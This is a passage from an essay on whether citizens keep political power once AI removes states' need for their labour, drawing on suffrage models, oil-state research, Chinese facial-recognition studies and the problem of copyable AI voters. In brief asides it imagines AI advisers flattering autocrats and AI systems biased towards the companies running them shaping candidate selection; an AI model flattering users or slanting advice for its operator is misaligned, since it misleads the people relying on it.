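where *s* is the cost of repression, *d* is what the elite loses each year under democracy, and *b* is the value it puts on next year's income compared with this year's. If *d* is 1 and *b* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 10. An elite that would have to spend 12 on repression shares the vote. If AI surveillance reduced the cost to 4, the same elite would use force.

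Other researchers think fear mattered less. *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?* argues that most of an elite may want more voters even without a threat, because politicians then compete by offering public services instead of favours to a few insiders. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2017) examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice explains at most about a third. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy but made mistakes, such as calling an election they lost or ignoring unrest until it overthrew them. Good AI advice might help future autocrats avoid such mistakes, although an AI system that flattered them could make them more overconfident.

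Leverage therefore explains some extensions of the vote but not all of them. Even where it does, people who lost their leverage would not necessarily lose the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's model cannot show whether they would, because it assumes that an elite never takes the vote back. They justify this assumption on the grounds that new voters are difficult to exclude once parties have formed around them. Yet in 1850, soon after a revolution had given all men the vote, France took it away from 2.8 million of them.

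### A vote that survives on paper

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. One is deliberate, through votes and consumer choices. The other is that institutions need people to function. AI could remove that need without anyone attacking votes or consumer choices, and the vote alone would then have to keep the state working for its citizens. Many separate decisions to replace people with cheaper software would be enough to cause this, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

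The essay series The Intelligence Curse, also from 2025, focuses more on ordinary people losing out to those who own AI. It compares a future AI economy to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its citizens. A government that needs skilled workers and taxpayers gets a return on schools and hospitals. If its income came from AI, that return would be much smaller, and the series predicts that the government would stop investing in people.

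Workers lose leverage over a government when less of its revenue comes from them. Suppose a state collects 80% of its revenue from workers and 20% from AI companies. A strike by half the workers would cost it 40% of its revenue. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it only 10%. The AI companies could then threaten to withhold 80%, so the bargaining power would have passed to them rather than disappeared.

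In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, said she does not expect the United States to abolish the vote under these conditions. In her scenario, party insiders choose candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over who will pay voters the most, and most voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

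Something similar happened without AI in Germany after 1870. All men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but the parliament could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside. A vote can be this weak even with high turnout and an honest count, so it would be more informative to see whether decisions on taxes, war and AI still change when a different party wins.

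Scenarios of gradual decline also depend on people failing to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Workers who saw their jobs disappearing could use the leverage they still had to demand limits or a share of the profits. The scenarios are more convincing if AI replaces people in a different order in each country and industry, so that those affected never have a common reason to act at the same time.

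### What oil states show

Oil lets a government raise money without much work from its citizens, so oil states offer a partial test of these predictions. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross published a statistical analysis of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared their dependence on oil exports with their later scores on a ten-point scale of democracy, adjusting for income, religion, past government and other differences. He found that being as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

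Ross considered several explanations for oil's effect on democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and it can buy support or pay for more repression. Countries that relied more on personal and business taxes became more democratic, but including these taxes in the analysis reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Ross found no harmful effect from exports of food and other crops. Farming employs far more people than oil does, and data centres, like oil wells, employ relatively few.

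Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011, using data that went back to 1800. Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that researchers cannot measure, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources one by one and concluded that at most eight might have suffered politically. Ross's result had also lost its statistical significance when he compared countries only with themselves.

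*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept better terms. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it, and about five times as often if only the larger producers count as oil countries.

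They also found a flaw in Haber and Menaldo's study of the 53 resource-rich countries, which did not compare them with countries that lacked such resources. Most of the 53 had become more democratic, but the countries without such resources had moved further towards democracy. Ross had an interest in defending his earlier finding, but the reanalysis used his critics' data and explains why long and short periods gave different results.

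If the same pattern holds for AI, it matters who receives the profits. A government that nationalised its AI industry would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. If private companies kept most of the profits and paid little tax, the government would still need money from its citizens, though the companies might gain influence over it in other ways.

The studies are a weaker guide to what would happen in established democracies. Andersen and Ross measured whether autocracies became democratic, not the reverse. Norway had universal suffrage by 1913 and found its first large oil field in 1969, when it already had strong courts, competitive parties and a working tax system. Masi et al. (2024) found that income from resources such as oil weakens governments' ability to raise taxes, but not where institutions constrain the executive.

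Norway was also fairly rich before it found oil. In Ross's model, a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Norway's experience offers limited reassurance about AI, because the country still needs its people. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay substantial taxes, and oil can't replace teachers, tax inspectors and police, as advanced AI might.

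### Facial recognition in China

A government can use oil money to pay for repression, but it can use AI to carry out some of the repression itself. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, they identified 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and compared them with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019.

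After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial recognition technology, and the area later had less unrest. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the technology caused at least part of this decline. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, Stanford University's summary of the research, reports that the purchases also stimulated AI innovation for both government and commercial use. Spending on repression can thus help fund better technology, which makes further repression cheaper.

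This is the most direct evidence that AI can lower the cost of repression in Aidt and Jensen's model. But the counts of unrest come from a database of news reports, so tighter censorship could account for some of the decline. Facial recognition also helps police officers find people without replacing the officers, so the study shows that AI can make a government's existing forces more effective, not that a government could do without them.

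A newer paper by the same team, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import it, and especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home. These imports coincide with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. The technology may contribute to the decline, but a government that is already becoming more repressive would also have reasons to buy it.

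The finding about weak democracies matters most for the vote. People in these countries can vote, but their courts and legislatures may be unable to stop a government from using surveillance against the opposition. If the opposition cannot organise a protest, it will also have more trouble organising a campaign.

### Could the vote outlast the need for citizens?

There are good reasons to think citizens could keep real power after the state stopped needing their work. But each of these reasons depends on arrangements that would have to exist before AI replaced most workers, because people would have less power to demand them afterwards.

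**Entrenched rights.** Qureshi objected to Hadshar's prediction that people who had fought for decades to get the vote would be outraged to lose it. Politicians also have selfish reasons to protect the vote, since those who win with poorer voters' support would lose office without it. Norway fits this view, because its democratic institutions kept working after it found oil.

However, rights last only if somebody enforces them, as the long exclusion of Black voters in the American South showed. To protect the vote from gradual loss, a country would need independent courts and election officials, and a constitution that the governing party could not change alone. Its legislature would also need to keep control of important decisions, since a constitution can guarantee elections to a parliament with little power.

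*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labour-replacing AI will make other sources of production, such as factories and data centres, more important. Citizens who owned part of these would have an income that did not depend on a job or the government's generosity. Shares with voting rights would also give them some say over the companies.

Citizens' shares in AI companies would be easier to take away than their ability to work. As Hadshar points out, a government can lock people up but cannot seize their labour and keep it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision because the constitution did not guarantee the dividend. Shares in AI companies would be safer if people owned them individually, acquired them before the companies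 became dominant, and could rely on courts that the government obeyed.

Even a highly automated state would probably need some officials and technicians to run its power stations, repair its data centres and supervise its AI systems. They could refuse to work for a government that cancelled an election. Their refusal would be an effective check only if they were numerous, hard to replace and protected from arbitrary dismissal, and if no single AI supplier or ministry controlled all their work.

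The few people a state still depends on might have different interests from other citizens. A ruler who depends on 2,000 engineers needs their consent, not that of 100 million voters, and could win it with high pay and special privileges. Past elites shared power when they needed many people to cooperate, so elites who need only a few people might share power only with them.

The three protections would work better together because shares give citizens the means to resist, courts protect the shares, and officials carry out the courts' orders. But all three could fail at once if the same government captured the courts, changed the ownership rules and automated the officials' jobs.

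### Voters that can be copied

No country lets AI systems vote. If some future AI systems had interests that deserved political protection, the principle of equal votes would seem to favour including them. But people can copy software quickly, which would break a voting system designed for humans, who take 18 years to grow up.

If the number of AI voters doubled every day, a single one would become 134,217,728 in 27 days. A day later, there would be more AI voters than Americans entitled to vote. The copies might all vote the same way, so anyone who could afford the computers could buy an election while obeying the rule of one vote per person.

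In a 2021 book chapter on sharing society with digital minds, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued that a society that admitted such minds as equal citizens could not safely allow both unlimited copying and an equal vote for every copy. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined a being that can split into many individuals and merge again. If it split the day before an election and merged the day after, it would be unclear how many votes it should have.

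The table shows what different rules would do with one AI voter and its copies.

| Rule | Votes for 134 million copies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 134 million | Whoever pays for the most copies can win |
| One vote shared by all copies | 1 | Copies that live apart for years may become different individuals |
| No vote until a copy is 18 years old | None at first, then 134 million | The rule only delays the problem |
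| A legal limit on copying | As many as the limit allows | Inspectors would have to find secret copies |
| A separate legislative chamber for AI voters | 134 million, but in one chamber only | Humans and AI systems would not have equal votes |

Sharing one vote removes the incentive to make copies before an election. It seems fair when the copies are new and nearly identical, but less so after 20 years, when each might have different work, friends and opinions. A law could give copies a larger share of a vote as they became more distinct. Someone would have to judge how different the copies were, and a government could bias that judgment in favour of its supporters.

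Limiting copies preserves equal votes for everyone who exists. It is more like states' existing control over immigration and naturalisation than a limit on human births, which most democracies would consider a serious violation of liberty. A country might let people make unlimited copies for work but admit only a fixed number as citizens each year. The rest would form a large population without political rights. If they had interests of their own, this would repeat the exclusion that universal suffrage was supposed to end.

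Separate chambers for humans and AI systems would let humans block laws that threatened them, much as Madison wanted each branch to be able to defend itself. But a human minority could also use its veto to keep AI citizens permanently inferior. Prussia once divided its voters into three classes by the taxes they paid, which gave the rich far more influence than their numbers justified. Separate chambers would need a better justification than protecting whoever already had power.

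Any of these rules would have to be in place before the first AI system could vote, and would need stronger protection than an ordinary law. Otherwise, a party could admit AI voters under a strict limit, win a majority with their support and then repeal the limit.
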